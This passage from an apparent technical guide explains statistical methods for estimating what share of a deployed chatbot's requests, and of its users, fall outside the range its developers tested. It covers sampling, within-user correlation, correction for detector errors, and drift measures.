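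Internet addresses are an even rougher stand-in for people. Hicke and Tomlinson used them to tell users apart in WildChat-4.8M, a larger version of the public chat collection, which gives a scrambled address for each conversation but no account. They dropped addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations, because these were probably shared networks. This removed only 3,099 addresses but 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. The remaining 1.8 million addresses average 1.4 conversations each. Some surely belong to the same people on different networks, and Hicke and Tomlinson treat their user-level results from WildChat with caution.

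Chatterji and colleagues' records also leave out users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, users who gave their age as under 18, anyone not logged in, deleted conversations, and closed or banned accounts. They cover only consumer plans, so people who use ChatGPT through an employer's or university's plan are missing too. These choices are reasonable for a study of consumer use, but an analyst can't assume that the missing people resemble the rest. Teenagers, for example, may well ask a health chatbot about different things.

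Use through business customers is harder to measure. When a hospital builds its own service on a developer's model, the developer may see one customer account where there are 50,000 patients. It can count the requests but not the people. The hospital could attach a scrambled patient identifier to each request, or count the patients itself and report the totals. Both options depend on the hospital's cooperation, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of information sharing among the obstacles to monitoring. Some customers also have agreements that bar the developer from keeping any of their data. The developer would need their permission to label requests as they arrive and keep only the labels.

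An analyst who knows how much traffic is missing from the records can easily bound the overall out-of-range share. Suppose that the records lack a tenth of all requests and that 4.88% of the recorded requests are out of range. If none of the missing requests are out of range, the overall share is 0.9 × 4.88% = 4.4%. If all of them are, it is 14.4%. A larger sample of the recorded requests would do almost nothing to narrow this wide interval.

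Analysts sometimes make the sampling frame worse when they clean the data. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), which measures how earlier messages in a conversation affect AI answers, excludes non-English conversations, records its software can't parse, and high-stakes medical, legal and financial requests. It also requires final messages to be between 2 and 96 words long. Of 1,477 conversations from its commercial source, 544 remain after these and other exclusions. The rules suit that experiment, which relies on models to judge the answers. If applied to the patient-information chatbot's data, they would remove many of the requests the analyst wanted to count.

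### How developers analyse private conversations

People tell chatbots things that they wouldn't want a stranger to read, so developers increasingly have software read the conversations and show researchers only the results. Anthropic's system for this is called Clio. As Tamkin and colleagues describe it, a typical analysis goes as follows:

1. Clio takes a random sample of conversations.
2. It records several attributes of each one. Software counts the turns, and a language model identifies the language and summarizes what the user wanted, under instructions to leave out private details.
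3. It converts the summaries into lists of numbers and groups similar ones into clusters.
4. It discards clusters that have too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from systems like this, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few.
5. A language model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, and a second check removes any cluster whose description reveals something private.
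6. Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's sorting on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it assigned 94% to the right broad category. In a separate privacy check on 5,000 real conversations, about 10% contained private information. Summarizing the conversations reduced that to about 1.5%, and the automated checker found none in the cluster descriptions.

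Clio's published figures describe conversations. In a sample of a million, over 10% were about developing web and mobile applications, but we can't infer what fraction of users ever asked about this, because a few programmers could account for many of those conversations. To protect privacy, Clio uses the number of accounts in a cluster to decide whether to keep it, but someone with many conversations is still counted many times.

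The published analyses also weight conversations differently. For some, Clio sampled conversations directly, so each had equal weight. For others, it sampled the model's replies and kept one per conversation, which favours long conversations. To measure the request share, an analyst should sample individual requests and keep all of them, even when several come from the same conversation.

The minimum cluster size is a more serious problem, because out-of-range inputs will often be rare and Clio removes rare clusters by design. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviours. However, an operator could compare each conversation with the tested cells while inside the private environment and release only the overall out-of-range share. That share might represent thousands of people even if no untested cell contained more than three.

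*How People Use ChatGPT* starts from a fixed list of labels. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations and one message from each. Software removed personal details, and then a language model labelled the message, using up to ten earlier messages for context because a message like "10 more" is impossible to classify alone. The researchers saw only the labels. They checked the labelling by comparing the model's labels with human ones on public WildChat conversations.

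When only one message is sampled per conversation, a message from a long conversation is less likely to be selected than a message sent on its own. The paper describes reweighting the sample to match the total number of messages each day, which corrects for differences in volume between days but not for differences in conversation length within a day. Its percentages of "messages" are therefore closer to percentages of conversations.

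The study also samples up to six messages from each person in a subset of about 130,000 users. Six random messages give an unbiased estimate of the fraction of a person's messages that are out of range, so the sample works for the mean personal share. Six messages are too few for the ever-affected share, because they would include a person's one out-of-range request among 32 only 19% of the time. Chatterji and colleagues used this subset because they could match it to public data on occupation and education, and they warn that it may not represent all users. Their data partner also withheld results for groups of fewer than 100 people.

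Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) come closest to a person-level measurement in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They linked each user's voice conversations through an internal identifier, used a model to check each conversation for emotional cues, and computed the proportion it flagged for each user. Averaging these proportions across users would give the mean personal share, measured in conversations rather than requests. They computed the proportions for a random group of voice users and, separately, for people who had ranked among the day's 1,000 heaviest voice users. The second group is useful for studying heavy use, but an average over both groups combined would not represent any real population of users.

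### Requests from the same person resemble each other

Someone who writes to the patient-information chatbot in Tagalog on Monday will probably write in Tagalog on Thursday. If nobody has tested the chatbot in Tagalog, both requests are out of range, and the analyst learns very little from the second. A sample of 10,000 requests therefore contains less information if it comes from 2,000 people than if it comes from 10,000.

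The within-user correlation, ρ, measures the strength of this resemblance. It is 0 when one of a person's requests being out of range doesn't change the chance that the next one is, and 1 when each person's requests are all in range or all out of range. If p is the request share and one of a person's requests is out of range, the chance that another of their requests is too is p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 4.88% and ρ = 0.3, that chance is 33%.

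The 0.3 is invented, but there is good reason to expect ρ to be well above zero. Hicke and Tomlinson found that people's behaviour differed far more between activity levels than it changed over time, and they call user habits "overwhelmingly sticky". Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues. ρ depends on the service and the cells, so an analyst should estimate it from a pilot. It equals the share of same-person pairs in which both requests are out of range, minus p², all divided by p(1 − p).

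The correlation increases the variance of the estimate by a factor called the design effect. A single request contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total count, and each ordered pair of requests from the same person adds ρp(1 − p). Person i has nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) such pairs. Adding everything up and dividing by the variance for independent requests gives

design effect = 1 + (ñ − 1)ρ, where ñ = (n₁² + n₂² + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

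Here ñ is the size-weighted mean, which is the average number of requests made by the sender of a randomly chosen request. For the chatbot it is (180,000 × 2² + 20,000 × 32²) / 1,000,000 = 21.2, while the average person sends 5 requests. The design effect is then 1 + 20.2 × 0.3 = 7.06.

If all 10,000 requests were independent, the 95% margin of error on 4.88% would be

1.96 × √(0.0488 × 0.9512 / 10,000) = 0.42 percentage points

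Multiplying the margin by √7.06, or 2.66, gives 1.12 points, so the sample supports a range of about 3.8% to 6.0%, rather than 4.5% to 5.3%. It is about as precise as a sample of 1,416 independent requests. Using the plain average of 5 instead of 21.2 is a common mistake, and would make the margin much too small, at 0.63 points.

Following the same people for longer hardly narrows the margin of error. If everyone kept up the same rate of use, the 2,000 users would send 40,000 requests over four weeks. But ñ would rise to 84.8 and, if the correlation stayed at 0.3, the design effect would rise to 26.1, leaving a margin of 1.08 points. To get the margin back to 0.42 points, the analyst would need about 14,000 users.

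For estimating the request share alone, it is better to sample requests than people. A random sample of 10,000 requests from the week's million has a margin of 0.42 points, however correlated each person's requests are, because it rarely includes many requests from one person. Sampling people and taking all their requests gives a wider margin, but the ever-affected share requires it. An operator who wants both shares can draw both samples, as Hicke and Tomlinson did.

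For the mean personal share, each person contributes one number, so the ordinary standard error of an average over 2,000 people is correct. In the example, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the margin on 9.2% is about 1.0 percentage point. Labelling one random request per person would take a fifth of the labels and give a margin of 1.3 points. If labels are expensive, it makes sense to label one request from each of many people.

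Several studies of chatbot conversations use at most one conversation per participant. *Beyond the Final Prompt* does this in its public dataset, and *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) repeats its estimates this way as a check. This removes the correlation between conversations from the same participant, but it also changes what the study measures. Everyone counts equally, so the result estimates an average over people. For the chatbot, the result would be 9.2% rather than 4.88%, and the difference would not be a sign of error.

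### Resampling by user

The design-effect formula assumes that all users have the same rate of out-of-range requests. Heavy users of the chatbot have a lower rate than light users, and requests with a lower rate vary less. If the correlation is 0.3 within each group, using each group's own rate gives a margin of about 0.85 points, so 1.12 is a cautious figure for planning. After the sample is collected, resampling can estimate the margin without assuming equal rates or a particular correlation.

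The method is known as the bootstrap, and here it has to work on people:

1. From the 2,000 sampled users, draw 2,000 at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will come up twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Each time a user comes up, include all of that user's requests.
3. Compute the share from this new set.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

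The same run gives intervals for all three shares. Resampling individual requests instead would break up each person's requests and produce the misleading 0.42 again.

The bootstrap works poorly when a few people dominate the sample. The example has about 200 heavy users among the 2,000, which is enough, but real use is more uneven. On Bing Copilot, the number of days people were active had a long tail, with many occasional users and a few very frequent ones. If one account in the sample sent 3,000 requests, the result would depend heavily on whether that account was drawn. The analyst can reduce the problem by sampling heavy and light users separately, resampling within each group, and weighting the groups by their real sizes. An account that sends 3,000 requests in a week is also worth checking, since it may be a program or a whole clinic.

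### When the sample contains no cases

If a sample contains no out-of-range requests of a particular kind, such as questions in an untested language, every bootstrap resample will also contain none, and the interval will run from zero to zero. That interval is wrong, because the original sample may have missed a rare case.

If a sample of n independent requests contains none outside the tested range, the 95% upper bound on the share of such requests in real use is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of finding none, drops to 5%. For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With none in 10,000 independent requests, the share could still be 0.03%. The same calculation gives the upper bound on the failure rate when every test case in a run passes.

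A random sample is quite likely to contain no cases of a rare event. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages indicate possible psychosis or mania. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain one case on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none.

For a sample of people, the n in the bound 3/n depends on whether the bound is for the share of users or the share of requests. If none of the 2,000 sampled chatbot users sent a question in the untested language, then at most 3/2,000 = 0.15% of users did so that week, or about 300 of the 200,000. This bound is sound because the 2,000 people were drawn independently. For the share of requests, 3/10,000 = 0.03% would be too low because it treats every request as independent. Using the effective sample of 1,416 gives 0.21%, but that assumes language is only as correlated within a person as out-of-range requests are in general,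 and language is probably more consistent than most features. In the worst case, all 300 people are heavy users who write only in the untested language. They would send 9,600 requests a week, or 0.96% of the total, which is 32 times the 0.03% bound.

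## Decide which inputs are out of range, and correct for the detector's mistakes

Each sampled request now needs a label, in range or out of range. A detector is any procedure that assigns this label, such as a few lines of code, a statistical score or a nurse reading transcripts. All detectors make mistakes. When out-of-range requests are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can double their apparent share, but an analyst who knows the detector's error rates can correct the estimate.

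### Rules and readers

If the range consists of cells, the simplest detector is a program that finds each request's cell and checks whether the tests covered it. Features such as length and the number of turns only need counting, but others, such as topic and language, take judgement. A person or a model has to read a request to tell its topic, and language-identification software has little text to work with in a one-word query.

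Mistakes about these features tend to make the detector overstate the out-of-range share. Most requests usually belong to a few common, well-tested cells, while many other cells hold few test cases or none. A request put in the wrong cell is therefore more likely to move out of the range than into it.

Human readers can apply a written definition to almost anything, but they are slow and expensive. Pinterest instead gives the definition to a language model, which labels a daily sample of posts for policy violations. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that this system is about 15 times faster than human review and costs less than a tenth as much, with decisions of comparable quality.

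Other language models do much worse at similar jobs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a model that checked the work of automated transaction agents in production and caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. A model also cannot determine which cells the developers tested, so it is better to ask it for a request's language and topic than to ask whether the request looks unusual.

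### Statistical scores

Written definitions are hard to apply to images or to a range that developers defined by distance. Analysts can instead score how unusual each input is and flag any that score above a threshold.

A classifier gives each possible label a raw score and converts these scores into probabilities. The highest probability is its confidence, and low confidence counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The energy score uses the overall size of the raw scores, which doesn't affect confidence. For example, raw scores of 2 and 0 give the same 88% confidence as 12 and 10, but very different energies. Both scores fail when a familiar input is ambiguous or when the model is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar one.

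Distance scores measure how far an input lies from familiar examples in the network's learned representation. One common version, the Mahalanobis distance, measures the distance to the centre of the nearest class, giving less weight to directions in which the familiar data vary a lot. Another measures the distance to the nearest stored examples. These scores miss unfamiliar inputs that the network represents much like familiar ones. To use them to detect inputs outside the validated range, an analyst has to replace the training examples with test cases.

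A domain classifier learns to tell test inputs from deployment inputs. It needs no labels beyond where each input came from, but it detects any difference between the two sets. Suppose half the test cases are about medication and half about appointments, while real use is 80% medication and 20% appointments. A classifier that attributes every medication question to real use and every appointment question to the tests will be right 65% of the time on an equal mixture of the two sets, even though every request is in range. Now suppose the mix of familiar topics matches the tests, but 4.88% of real requests are about something new. The best possible classifier will be right only 52.4% of the time.

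The analyst needs a threshold to turn a score into a label. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) explains that ranking a new input's score among the scores of held-out familiar inputs limits the false-alarm rate. With 999 held-out in-range requests, the analyst could flag a new request if fewer than 50 of them look as unusual or more so. This rule flags at most 5% of in-range requests on average, provided that new in-range requests resemble the held-out ones. The 5% limit doesn't show how many out-of-range requests the detector will catch.

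That number can be very low. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) set thresholds that let through 95% of familiar images, and every supervised model it tested also let through most of the unfamiliar ones. Researchers often summarize a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores as more unusual than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, distance scores were the best of the four families of detectors, but their AUROC averaged only 0.553. Even that average is optimistic, because it uses whichever distance score worked best in each of the 264 settings.

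### Do these scores measure the right thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scoring formulas won't fix this. Training a network only to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes an aeroplane from both. Its confidence measures uncertainty between the two labels, and its representation measures whether the features it uses look unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from outside the training distribution.

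A small network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. Its representations of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Familiar photographs containing several objects caused the opposite problem for confidence scores. These photographs have more than one right label, so the model was unsure about them, and the scores barely separated them from unfamiliar photographs (AUROC about 0.6).

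Li and colleagues also go through the usual remedies:

- Combining confidence with distance helped on some datasets and not on others.
- Training the model to be unsure about a set of outliers cost over 10 points of accuracy on altered versions of familiar images, which a useful model ought to handle.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for inputs like the examples in it. With cups and skyscrapers as examples, the model recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.
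- Ensembles and similar methods measure uncertainty about the model's parameters, which shrinks as the familiar data grow, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.
- Larger models did better, but slowly. On the harder image test, Li and colleagues estimate that the largest still had over 5% of error that no detector using its features could remove.

The last estimate depends on a linear classifier that was trained on both kinds of input, so a more flexible detector might remove some of that error. Most of the experiments also use image classifiers. In one of the few text experiments, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was as confident on two other datasets as on its own. But one of those datasets has the same task, so the model's confidence on it may have been justified.

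No one seems to have rebutted the objection outright, but some work qualifies it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) shows that a faulty benchmark can make a detector look worse than it is. On a collection of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. Memos were supposed to be the unfamiliar class, but they had been in the training data, so it was correct to classify them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The same fault doesn't explain most poor results, though. In 19 settings without it, a classifier with access to labels could distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs almost perfectly using the model's responses, and no detector without labels matched it.

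Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend the likelihood ratio, which compares an input's probability under the unfamiliar distribution with its probability under the familiar one. Li and colleagues agree that a detector should estimate this ratio. It is hard to estimate because developers rarely know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. Hodge and colleagues report that detectors trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs tend to do better than other detectors, but *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) cites theoretical work that found no general guarantee that such a detector will work on other kinds of unfamiliar input.

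*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses separate monitors for three problems: inputs outside the stated operating conditions, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs on which the model is likely to fail. A model can do well on unfamiliar inputs and badly on familiar ones, so none of these monitors can replace another.

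The objection is even more serious when measuring the validated range, because the model's confidence doesn't show what the developers tested or how well the system performed. If there is a written definition, the detector should apply it. Scores are more useful for choosing which requests a person should read.

### Correct the flagged share

Suppose that the detector for the patient-information chatbot flags 80% of out-of-range requests (its sensitivity) and 5% of in-range ones (its false-positive rate). Both rates are invented. Applied to the whole week, it gives these results:

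| | Out of range | In range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 39,040 | 47,560 | 86,600 |
| Not flagged | 9,760 | 903,640 | 913,400 |
| Total | 48,800 | 951,200 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags 8.66% of requests, but only 4.88% are out of range, and 55% of the flags are false. This happens even though the detector isn't unusually bad, because in-range requests outnumber the others by about 19 to 1, and wrongly flagging even a small fraction of them produces many false flags. If half of all requests were out of range, only 6% of the same detector's flags would be false. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) connects this dependence on prevalence to the base-rate fallacy, the common mistake of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is.

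Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests. Rogan and Gladen gave the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Let π be the true out-of-range share, q the flagged share, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Flags come from both kinds of request, so

q = s·π + f·(1 − π) = f + (s − f)·π

Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (s − f)

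For the chatbot, the corrected share is (8.66% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 3.66% / 75% = 4.88%. The formula also corrects the mean personal share if the error rates are the same for everyone. It does not correct the ever-affected share, because a person's chance of getting at least one false flag grows with each request.

For rare events, the false-positive rate matters far more than sensitivity. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to content that violates a policy, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false, so they tune their language model mainly to avoid false positives. Cutting the chatbot detector's false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would bring the flagged share down to 4.86%. This would almost equal the true share, but only because the 9,512 false flags would nearly cancel the 9,760 missed requests. If the true share doubled, the flagged share would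 rise to only 8.7% and the two would no longer match.

Dividing by s − f, which statisticians call Youden's J, also magnifies errors in the flagged share. An error of one percentage point becomes 1.3 points in the corrected share when J is 0.75, and 5 points when J is 0.2. If J is zero, the detector flags in-range and out-of-range requests at the same rate, so the flags contain no information about the true share.

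Estimating the false-positive rate from too few cases can make the corrected figure too imprecise to use. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) gives the example of a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. A separate validation study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave 1 false positive among 32 people without HIV. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would have been 5.7% if the validation study had found no false positives, and about −1% if it had found two.

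A negative estimate means the flagged share is lower than the assumed false-positive rate. This can happen by chance in a small sample. In a large sample, at least one of the error rates must be wrong for these requests, and rounding the estimate up to zero would hide the problem.

### When the error rates drift

The formula can use error rates from an earlier study, and a change in the true share since then does not cause bias. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the proportion of positive cases in the data used to measure a language model's error rates, and the average bias of the corrected estimates stayed below 0.007.

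This correction works only if the detector's error rates stay the same. Suppose the chatbot detector's false-positive rate rises from 5% to 7%, perhaps because its supplier updated the language model behind it. The true share is still 4.88%, but the flagged share rises to 10.56%. An analyst who still uses 5% will calculate (10.56% − 5%) / 75% = 7.4%, and report that out-of-range use has grown by half.

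Sensitivity can change even if the detector stays the same. Suppose it catches 90% of requests in untested languages but only 50% of those that are out of range because the conversation is too long. If three-quarters of out-of-range requests are in untested languages, the overall sensitivity is 80%. If the mix shifts so that three-quarters are in conversations that are too long, sensitivity drops to 60%. The flagged share then falls to 7.68% and the corrected share to 3.6%, although the true share hasn't changed.

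Published studies often have to assume that error rates measured on a small set of examples also hold for the larger set they are applied to. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether reviewers of scientific papers raised similar points. It measures the model's sensitivity on 70 pairs and its specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) on 94, then applies both rates to 65,704 pairs. The larger set includes comparisons between two human reviewers, which the smaller set lacked. The paper calls the assumption plausible but untested.

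There is good evidence that using one set of error rates for different groups can fail badly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one language model grade biology answers from two others. The grader's J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Using the same error rates for both models in this subject could make the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence. A detector's accuracy could differ just as much between requests from nurses and requests from patients.

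Correction also doesn't help when the detector finds nothing. In one set of cases in *Catching One in Five*, the language model reported no defects. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such an insensitive check provides almost no information about the true rate.

### Hand-label a fresh subsample

The best protection is to have people label a random subsample of requests from the current period, applying the written definition without seeing the detector's answer. Dobi and colleagues check their labelling model against the majority vote of three human labels. They draw a random validation subsample from the same daily sample they use to measure prevalence, so the error rates describe the content people saw.

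Labelling a random sample can take a lot of work. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) notes that when violations are rare, it is hard to collect enough positive cases to measure sensitivity. An analyst who labels 2,000 random chatbot requests would expect to find about 98 that are out of range, which is enough to estimate an 80% sensitivity only to within 8 percentage points.

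But an analyst who has labels for the current week doesn't need to know the sensitivity. The fraction of the 2,000 that people labelled out of range is already an unbiased estimate of the share. Prediction-powered inference improves on it by using the detector's flags on all the other requests. In the version called PPI++, the estimate is

hand-labelled share + λ × (flagged share of all requests − flagged share of the subsample)

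Suppose that people label 4.5% of the subsample out of range, and the detector flags 8.25% of the subsample but 8.66% of the full week. The subsample contains slightly too few flagged requests, so it probably also contains slightly too few out-of-range ones. The weight λ sets how far to adjust for this, and a value of about 0.44 gives the smallest margin here. The estimate becomes 4.5% + 0.44 × 0.41% = 4.68%. If the detector drifts, the best value of λ changes and the estimate loses some precision, but it stays unbiased because the two flagged shares are equal on average whatever the detector's error rates are.

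Using the flags to decide which requests people read is better still. Suppose people label 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged requests, and find that 45.1% of the flagged and 1.07% of the unflagged ones are out of range. If 8.66% of all requests are flagged, the out-of-range share is 8.66% × 45.1% + 91.34% × 1.07% = 4.88%. Dobi and colleagues similarly use a risk score to choose which posts to label, then weight each post to undo the effect of that choice.

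All of these methods can use the same number of hand labels, but their precision differs considerably:

| How the analyst uses 2,000 hand labels | 95% margin on 4.88% |
|---|---|
| Random subsample, hand labels alone | 0.94 points |
| Random subsample, to estimate error rates for the Rogan–Gladen formula | 1.35 points |
| Random subsample with PPI++ | 0.77 points |
| 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged requests | 0.64 points |

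The margins hold if the detector has labelled the full week and the hand-labelled requests are independent. The Rogan–Gladen formula does worse than ignoring the detector, because it uses the hand labels only to estimate the detector's error rates and then magnifies the uncertainty in those rates. It helps in weeks with no new hand labels, when the analyst has to assume that the error rates haven't changed.

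A compromise is to pool labels over a period short enough that the detector's accuracy stays roughly stable. *Measuring the evolution of camera distance across a century of film* (2026) uses labels from a moving 25-year window to correct a classifier of film shots, whose accuracy varies with the age of the film. For a chatbot, the window might be a month.

An operator can also keep a fixed set of labelled requests and run the detector on it every week. If the flags on this set change, the detector has changed. This helps with the problem *Who Drifted* (2026) describes of telling a change in the judge from a change in the system under evaluation. A fixed set won't reveal that the detector misses a new kind of request, so the operator still needs fresh labels.

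### Estimate the share without labels

Mixture proportion estimation tries to do without hand labels. It treats real use as a mixture of requests like the test cases and novel requests about which the analyst knows nothing. Take some kind of request, A. Let T be its share of the test cases, D its share of real use, and O its unknown share of the novel requests. If the familiar part of real use has the same make-up as the test set, then

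D = (1 − π)·T + π·O

O can't be negative, so π is at least 1 − D/T. If no novel request is of kind A, O is zero and π equals 1 − D/T. Suppose 20% of the test cases are English questions about visiting hours, but they make up only 19.02% of real use. Their share is lower because real use also includes novel requests, whose estimated share is 1 − 19.02/20 = 4.9%.

This method requires a kind of request that is common in the tests and never novel. Without one, the data can't determine the share of novel requests, because some of them look just like familiar ones. If 5% of the novel requests were also of kind A, the estimate would drop to 3.7%. The estimate is therefore a lower bound, as long as the familiar requests are distributed like the test set.

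That condition is much harder to meet. If a hospital puts its visiting hours on a poster and these questions fall to 18% of real use, the method will estimate that 10% of requests are novel. Like Good–Turing estimation, the method also needs test cases in their natural proportions. Even if everything else is right, a random test set of 2,000 cases leaves a margin of error of over 8 percentage points on the 4.9%. Searching many kinds of request for the lowest ratio D/T adds more error, because some ratios will be low by chance. The method can detect a large influx of novel requests, but it measures a share of a few percent poorly.

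*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) describes a less ambitious method that uses labelled examples of both classes. It sorts detector scores into bins and finds the mixture of the two classes that best fits the scores in real use. The method needs no threshold, but it assumes that scores within each class are distributed as they were in the labelled data, so drift can also make its estimate wrong.

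### Why a measure of change is not a share

Two-sample tests check whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways of running them on images. They reduced each image to a short list of numbers, then tested whether the numbers differed between the original and the new data. They altered 10%, 50% or all of the new images, for example by adding noise or rotating them, and varied the sample from 10 to 10,000 images. The best approach used the outputs of an already trained classifier as the numbers. Rabanser and colleagues state that their framework can't decide whether a single input is out of distribution.

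The p-value from such a test also can't serve as the out-of-range share, because it measures how surprising the difference would be if nothing had changed, and it depends heavily on the sample size. A trivial change in the mix of topics will be statistically significant with a million requests, while a test on a hundred could easily miss a true out-of-range share of 5%.

Divergence scores measure the size of a difference, but they mix up how many inputs are new with how different they are. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) shows this most clearly. It converts every input into a representation, averages each set, and takes the distance between the two averages. If a share π of real use is novel and the rest matches the test set, the average moves by π times the distance between novel and tested inputs:

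MMD(tests, real use) = π × MMD(tests, novel inputs)

An MMD of 0.02 could mean that 2% of requests are novel at a distance of 1, or 20% at a distance of 0.1. Calculating the share from the MMD requires already knowing how far the novel requests are from the tested ones.

The population stability index, which is popular in credit scoring, sorts inputs into bins and adds up (a − e) × ln(a/e), where e is a bin's share in the tests and a is its share in real use. By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 means little change and one over 0.25 means a major change. In the earlier example, where the mix of two well-tested topics went from 50:50 to 80:20, the index is 0.42, although nothing is out of range. If the two topics instead stay in balance and 4.88% of requests go to a topic with no test cases, e is zero for that topic and the index is infinite. Analysts avoid this by replacing the zero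 with a small number. The index is 0.30 if they use 0.01% and 0.06 if they use 1%, so the same change can look major or negligible depending on an arbitrary choice.

MAUVE, the similarity measure that Seegmiller and Preum used on chatbot prompts, compares how often two collections of text fall into the same clusters. Their average of 0.05 between prompts from different places doesn't mean that 95% of the prompts were new. A change in the popularity of familiar subjects also lowers the score, and the result depends on the representation and the number of clusters. (Whether such scores predict a fall in performance is a separate question.)

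Later work has adapted these methods to text and to continuous monitoring. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Fiddler AI, a monitoring software company, had used for 18 months. The system groups baseline texts into clusters, assigns each new text to the nearest one, and computes a divergence between the baseline and new cluster sizes. A text on a new subject still goes into the nearest old cluster, so the system can't count novel inputs. *Who Drifted* builds on tests that stay valid however often someone looks at the results, whereas an ordinary test at the 5% level, run every day, will eventually raise a false alarm. Tests like these take little compute, so an operator can run them on all traffic and have people label a new random sample of requests when one raises an alarm.

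## Convert requests into people

The hypothetical patient-information chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests a week, of which 48,800 are out of range. The ever-affected share is the fraction of users who sent at least one out-of-range request, and it depends on how those requests are spread among users.

### How many people were affected at least once

Suppose first that requests are independent, so that one out-of-range request doesn't make a person's next one more likely to be out of range. A light user sends 2 requests, each with a 10% chance of being out of range. The chance that both are in range is 0.9² = 81%, so 19% of light users have at least one out-of-range request. A heavy user sends 32 requests, each with a 2% chance of being out of range, so the share of heavy users with at least one is 1 − 0.98³² = 47.6%.

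Now suppose that a tenth of light users and a fiftieth of heavy users send only out-of-range requests, and everyone else sends none.

| | Light users | Heavy users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 180,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Affected if requests are independent | 34,200 (19%) | 9,500 (47.6%) | 43,700 (21.9%) |
| Affected if it is always the same people | 18,000 (10%) | 400 (2%) | 18,400 (9.2%) |

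The request share is 4.88% and the mean personal share is 9.2% in both cases, so an analyst can't use either figure to tell which case is closer to the truth. The number of people affected would be highest, and higher than under independence, if nobody sent more than one out-of-range request. It would then be 48,800, or 24.4%. From the group totals alone, an analyst can conclude only that between 9.2% and 24.4% of people were affected.

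The number of people behind a given number of out-of-range requests depends on what puts those requests out of range. An untested language or a rare disease can affect the same person's requests repeatedly, while anyone can send a blurred photograph or an oddly worded question. Phang and colleagues found strong clustering when they ran classifiers for emotional cues on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy ChatGPT voice users. For most of the classifiers, most users almost never triggered them or did so in fewer than 1% of conversations. Only users in the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

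The within-user correlation of 0.3 from the sampling example gives a result in between. For a light user, the chance that both requests are in range rises from 81% to 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 83.7%, so 16.3% of light users are affected. For heavy users, with 32 requests each, the correlation alone doesn't determine the share affected, so the analyst also needs a model of how people differ. The beta-binomial model, a common choice, gives each person a fixed out-of-range rate drawn from a beta distribution. Under this model, 12.7% of heavy users are affected, which brings the total to about 31,900 people, or 15.9% of all users. Heavy users are now less likely to be affected than light users, although they were much more likely to be when requests were independent.

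A longer period widens the gap between these cases. If the same 200,000 people keep up their rate of use for four weeks, the shares are:

| | One week | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent requests | 21.9% | 60.5% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 15.9% | 31.6% |
| Always the same people | 9.2% | 9.2% |

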